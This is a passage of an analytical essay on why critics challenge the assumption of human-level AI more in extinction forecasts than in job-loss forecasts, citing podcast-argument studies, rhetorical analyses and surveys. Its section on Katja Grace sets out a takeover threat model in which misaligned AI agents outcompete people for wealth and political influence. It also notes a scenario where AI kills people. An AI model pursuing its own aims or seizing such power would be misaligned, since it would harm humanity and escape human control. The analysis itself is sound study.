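| Coxon and Hubinger, 2026: AI could kill everyone within about ten years | Yes, and superintelligence as well | Yes, with little argument | Marcus (the date), a trade columnist (the methods), Pinker (the idea of superintelligence), Ball (the speakers' authority) |
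| *AI 2027*: superintelligence by December 2027 | Yes, though AI may find the missing methods itself | Yes, with numbers and code | titotal, over the growth curve |

Critics of the two extinction claims challenged the assumption, while critics of Amodei's forecast mostly did not. This is most likely because many job forecasts don't depend on human-level AI, and those that do also contain steps that are easier to challenge. Wording, fear and commercial interest explain less of the difference. Deference to experts matters mainly for officials, who sometimes accept the assumption without asking about it.

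### The same contrast in a larger set of arguments

Five cases are too few to establish a pattern. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews in which many scientists and technology executives discuss AI. Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, and a third model resolved differences between their results. The models then grouped arguments that relied on the same causal story.

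The table compares guests who were optimistic about extinction with guests who were optimistic about jobs. The totals come from adding up the published catalogue, and the last row involves some judgement about what to include.

| | Extinction | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Most common optimistic argument | There is no credible path to superintelligence soon (10 times) | Automating routine tasks moves people to higher-level work (18 times) |
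| All optimistic arguments | 101 | 80 |
| Those that call AI weak, distant or slow to develop | about 20 | 5 |

Optimists therefore disputed AI's abilities or their timing about three times as often when the subject was extinction. But about four-fifths of their arguments on extinction did not challenge the assumption either. Some guests argued that machines would have no drive to dominate because they did not evolve, others argued that the real danger is people who misuse AI, and others argued that advanced AI would help prevent other catastrophes.

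Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which is better evidence that the arguments were extracted correctly than that they were grouped correctly. The guests are also an unusual sample, and Koçak and colleagues do not claim to explain why anyone argued the way they did.

### Job claims that can do without the assumption

Critics have no reason to challenge the assumption when a claim doesn't depend on it. The White House could plan for job losses while calling human-level machines unlikely, and Amodei's 2025 forecast requires only models that can do a junior analyst's work. Most of the worried podcast guests made similar claims. Only about ten of their 37 arguments about jobs describe machines that take over work in general. The rest are about topics like routine office work, widening inequality, or schools and governments that adapt too slowly.

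In one of the pairs that Koçak and colleagues compare, Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio can argue about jobs without mentioning the pace of AI progress. They agree that AI will eliminate jobs but disagree about whether the gains will spread, whether displaced workers will recover without help, and whether governments should treat the change as urgent. In another pair, the pace of progress is central to the argument about extinction. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

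This explanation doesn't cover the stronger job claims. In June 2026 Amodei warned of large and lasting job losses, which would require AI that also does most of the new work, but his critics still answered mainly with employment figures. It also doesn't explain why speakers at the Munk debate spent much of the evening discussing dates, although the motion didn't depend on one.

### Unemployment has precedents

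Someone can disagree with a job forecast and still accept all its claims about the machines, because past machines destroyed jobs and most people eventually found others. Altman's remark about the lamplighter is an example of this argument. Eight guests on the podcast made the general point that new jobs had made up for the old ones.

Koçak and colleagues also sorted the disagreements by type. Forecasts account for 48% of the basic disagreements about jobs, compared with 26% for extinction. The disputed forecast about jobs is mostly whether new work will replace the old, as it has before, rather than the AI timeline that people are expected to dispute in the extinction debate.

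There is no record of humanity coexisting with a more intelligent machine. LeCun offered the nearest substitute when he told Fridman that technological breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures. Yampolskiy holds that people can recover from a computer security failure but not from extinction. Two guests went further and rejected any estimate of the probability of AI doom, because a valid one would need previous cases. With no past outcomes to argue about, critics are more likely to ask whether such machines are coming at all.

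This account fits most of the cases, including the dispute between Marcus and Coxon. It explains which reply critics choose, but the reply isn't always a good one. Answering "AI will do all our work" with the example of the lamplighter fails if AI can do the new jobs as well. Someone who replies this way has accepted the assumption, although it undermines her answer.

### Wording that takes the assumption for granted

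People may object less to the assumption when the speaker presupposes it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines a sentence from an essay that Altman published in September 2024: "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Calling it *the path* implies that the destination already exists and people only have to walk there. Altman also puts the Intelligence Age at the end of a series that starts with the Stone Age, which makes it look like the next stage of history. By contrast, "companies are spending heavily in the hope of building machines as capable as people" would prompt readers to ask whether the companies will succeed. Barkett studied only how the text is written, and says this can't show whether readers are persuaded.

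According to Koçak and colleagues, podcast guests stated 95% of their forecasts openly, but left unstated 43% of their value judgements, 40% of their definitions and 32% of their claims about cause and effect. The figure for forecasts may be too high, because the models worked from summaries of the interviews. A guest who said "when AI does all the work" may appear in the summary as predicting that AI will do all the work, and the presupposition would then count as an open forecast.

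The cases give little support to this explanation either. The Munk debaters argued about dates and methods that were not in their motion. Amodei's remark that workers are "unaware that this is about to happen" presupposes the job losses, but economists questioned those losses anyway. Openness seems to affect the quality of the challenge. titotal had a published growth curve to examine, while several of Coxon's critics discussed his qualifications and his former employer instead.

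### Unwelcome conclusions

People may also look harder for faults in an argument when they dislike its conclusion. Few conclusions are less welcome than extinction, and people do challenge the assumption when it is used to predict extinction. Six of the worried podcast guests blamed complacency or denial for the neglect of AI safety, sometimes accusing researchers of avoiding a disturbing idea.

Their opponents have psychological explanations as well. One guest attributed the fear of AI to prominent men in science who are used to being the cleverest person in the room. Two others blamed a century of stories about robot takeovers. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Hinton thinks technological optimists and pessimists differ more in mood than in technical judgement, and attributes his own worry to being "mildly depressed". These accounts can't all show who is right,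 since each side can use one to dismiss the other.

There is some evidence that pessimists expect more resistance. Their arguments on the podcast have 5.9 premises on average, against 5.5 for optimists and 5.3 for neutral guests. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue their case more fully. But the gap between pessimists and optimists is less than half a premise, and the figures don't separate claims about extinction from claims about jobs.

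In Anthropic's 2025 survey, far more Americans worried about job loss than about a rogue AI. If people questioned the assumption mainly because they disliked the conclusion, they should often question it in forecasts about work too.

Pleasant forecasts can also draw criticism. *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's essay of October 2024, predicted that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, curing most diseases and doubling the human lifespan. Almost everyone would welcome that, and the prediction relies on very capable AI at least as much as the warnings do. Scholars such as Barkett still criticised it, accusing the heads of AI companies of presenting an uncertain future as inevitable. So disliking a conclusion may make people criticise a forecast more, but it doesn't determine which premise they criticise.

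### Interests and authority

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that people should ask whether human-level AI is on the way and whether it will transform society before they ask whether it will help or harm humanity, but that they often skip that first question. Their example is a speech that UN secretary-general António Guterres gave less than two weeks after the extinction statement of May 2023. He cited the developers' warnings and concluded, "We must take those warnings seriously". He treated the statement as the view of experts in general, although experts were divided on that first question.

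The assumption may go unchallenged in some claims because experts make them. Most politicians can't assess a neural network, so they rely on the people who build them. Fisher and Severini doubt that this expertise extends to long-range forecasts, which depend on views about history as well as computing. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that technological progress would become almost vertical by 2025. Sceptics who extrapolate have made mistakes too. Theodore Modis, who thinks growth eventually levels off, expected internet use to settle at around 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

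They are also suspicious of the surveys that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* to support a date around the middle of the century. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the surveys, so enthusiasts may have been overrepresented and their hopes may have been reported as scientific findings. That criticism is fair, but it can't fully explain early dates, because AI Impacts later surveyed thousands of published researchers and also got dates in the 2040s for machines that can do every task.

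According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who expects human-level AI soon must show that intelligence can exist outside biology, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This is a reasonable demand of theories that describe all of history as one accelerating curve. A forecast for the next five years requires less, because it can assume only that measured trends, such as METR's time horizons, will continue a little longer.

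Other critics focus more on money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) defines deep hype as long-term overpromising about a transformed civilisation, set too far ahead for anyone to check now. Promoters describe AGI as close enough to deserve investment today but distant enough that they never have to explain why it hasn't arrived. The vagueness of the term helps them. OpenAI and Microsoft, for instance, reportedly agreed on a benchmark for AGI of at least $100 billion in profits, which has little to do with matching human intelligence.

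The definition fits open-ended promises of abundance better than the cases in this comparison. Amodei's job forecast, Coxon's warning and *AI 2027* all have deadlines, after which people can see whether they were wrong. The statements that Belsunces Gonçalves collects come mostly from different people. Shane Legg of DeepMind gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026, and Demis Hassabis said 2030. These dates show that the three disagreed, but not that anyone moved a date to raise money.

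Barkett compares Altman's 2024 essay with Amodei's and finds the same four moves in both:

- **Disclaiming prophecy.** Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts the defeat of most disease.
- **Making AGI part of history's direction.** Altman has his series of ages, and Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and that AI can get it there faster.
- **Admitting risks without changing the forecast.** Altman grants that the story won't be entirely positive and says in the same sentence that the benefits are tremendous.
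- **Making the companies seem necessary.** Neither essay says much about the author's business, but the future it describes depends on what such businesses build.

Barkett infers that this way of writing comes from the position of these companies, and not just from their leaders' personalities. That may be right, but imitation could explain part of the similarity, as Barkett accepts. The comparison also lacks an essay by an enthusiast with nothing to sell, who might write the same way.

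Commercial interest does not easily explain why critics treat the claims about extinction and jobs differently. Amodei signed the extinction statement and made the job forecast as head of the same company, with the same investors. If critics were responding to his motives, they should have questioned the assumption equally in both. The 2016 reports don't fit this explanation either. The White House also consulted private-sector experts then, and they said general AI was decades away.

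A motive also doesn't make a claim false, as the critics accept. Barkett writes that the point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong, and Fisher and Severini say they don't mean to delegitimise the belief in transformative AI. The investor Marc Andreessen, who has a great deal of money in AI, in turn accuses some of those who warn about it of wanting regulation that would protect their own companies from competition.

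### When unemployment and extinction are the same issue

Everything so far treats extinction and job loss as separate subjects. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, disputes that. Grace, the first author of the 2017 survey of AI researchers, wrote in April that many people regard moderate unemployment as realistic and extinction as science fiction, but that in likely scenarios the two happen together. Her case for extinction has three steps:

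1. People will make AI that does everything better than humans.
2. They will turn it into agents that act in the world independently and do what they want.
3. They will fail to make those agents want the right things.

An AI that deliberately kills everyone is only one possible result, and she considers it an extreme one. People normally get what they want by earning wages, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. Agents better at all of these would gradually win the resources and influence that people now have. Unemployment is the most visible part of this. She finds it implausible that humans could be unemployable and still do well at political strategy.

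Pensioners are a counterexample, because they earn no wages yet keep their savings, votes and legal protection. But other people run the institutions that protect them. If AI agents were better than people at politics and persuasion too, those institutions would protect humans only as long as the agents allowed it. Grace thinks humans could stay safe without jobs if AI cared about them in the right way.

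Whether her argument applies depends on how much work AI can do and whose aims it serves.

| | AI does what its owners want | AI agents pursue aims of their own |
|---|---|---|
| AI does some jobs | Some people lose work, and people stay in control | The agents can do harm, but they still depend on people for much else |
| AI does every job | Paid work ends, and the owners hold most of the power | The situation Grace describes |

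Amodei's 2025 forecast belongs in the top row. A bank can replace half its trainees with software without creating a rival for political power, and Grace herself says that losing access to jobs alone would be a huge upheaval but would probably not mean extinction. So the people she describes, who worry about moderate unemployment but dismiss the risk of extinction, may be consistent.

To accept full automation but reject her conclusion, they would have to argue that people can keep the machines obedient or that the machines will never have aims of their own. Many of the optimistic podcast guests argue this.

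Tegmark's third scenario in the Munk interviews is close to Grace's. Companies and armies hand over decisions to machines because they have to compete. The darker ending of *AI 2027* also belongs in the bottom right of the table, although in that ending the AI kills people outright. Full automation helps lead to extinction in both scenarios, so one challenge to the assumption would count against both predictions.

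### Cases that run the other way

The subject of a claim doesn't always determine whether people challenge the assumption. Some economists question it when they discuss work. Fisher and Severini place Acemoglu among the firmest sceptics, because he limited his estimate to ten years and distrusted longer forecasts of what AI would do for research. His doubt about tasks with no clear measure of success also challenges present methods, because he expects AI to learn such tasks mostly by copying people and so not to outperform them.

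Other economists doubt that progress will keep its pace. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, as the easier discoveries run out. If that continued, AI would have to make researchers twice as productive every 13 years just to keep progress constant. This is a reason to doubt a technological explosion, but AI that doubled research productivity within a few years would more than offset the decline. Some economists do expect AI to transform productivity, especially if AGI arrives.

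Officials and military analysts, however, sometimes accept the assumption in claims about security. Belsunces Gonçalves reports that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute with close ties to the military, have compared AGI to nuclear technology. He also reports that policy circles warn of a race with China despite doubts about whether and when AGI will be feasible. President Trump endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure plan, which its supporters justified partly by the need to stay ahead.

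Like the companies that invest in AI, these officials may be acting on only a small chance of AGI. But such decisions can make the assumption more likely to come true. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI ever becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

Racing China to superintelligence and halting the training of large models both make sense only if superintelligence is fairly close. A government applies a double standard if it asks for proof of that timeline before restricting AI companies but not before helping them go faster.
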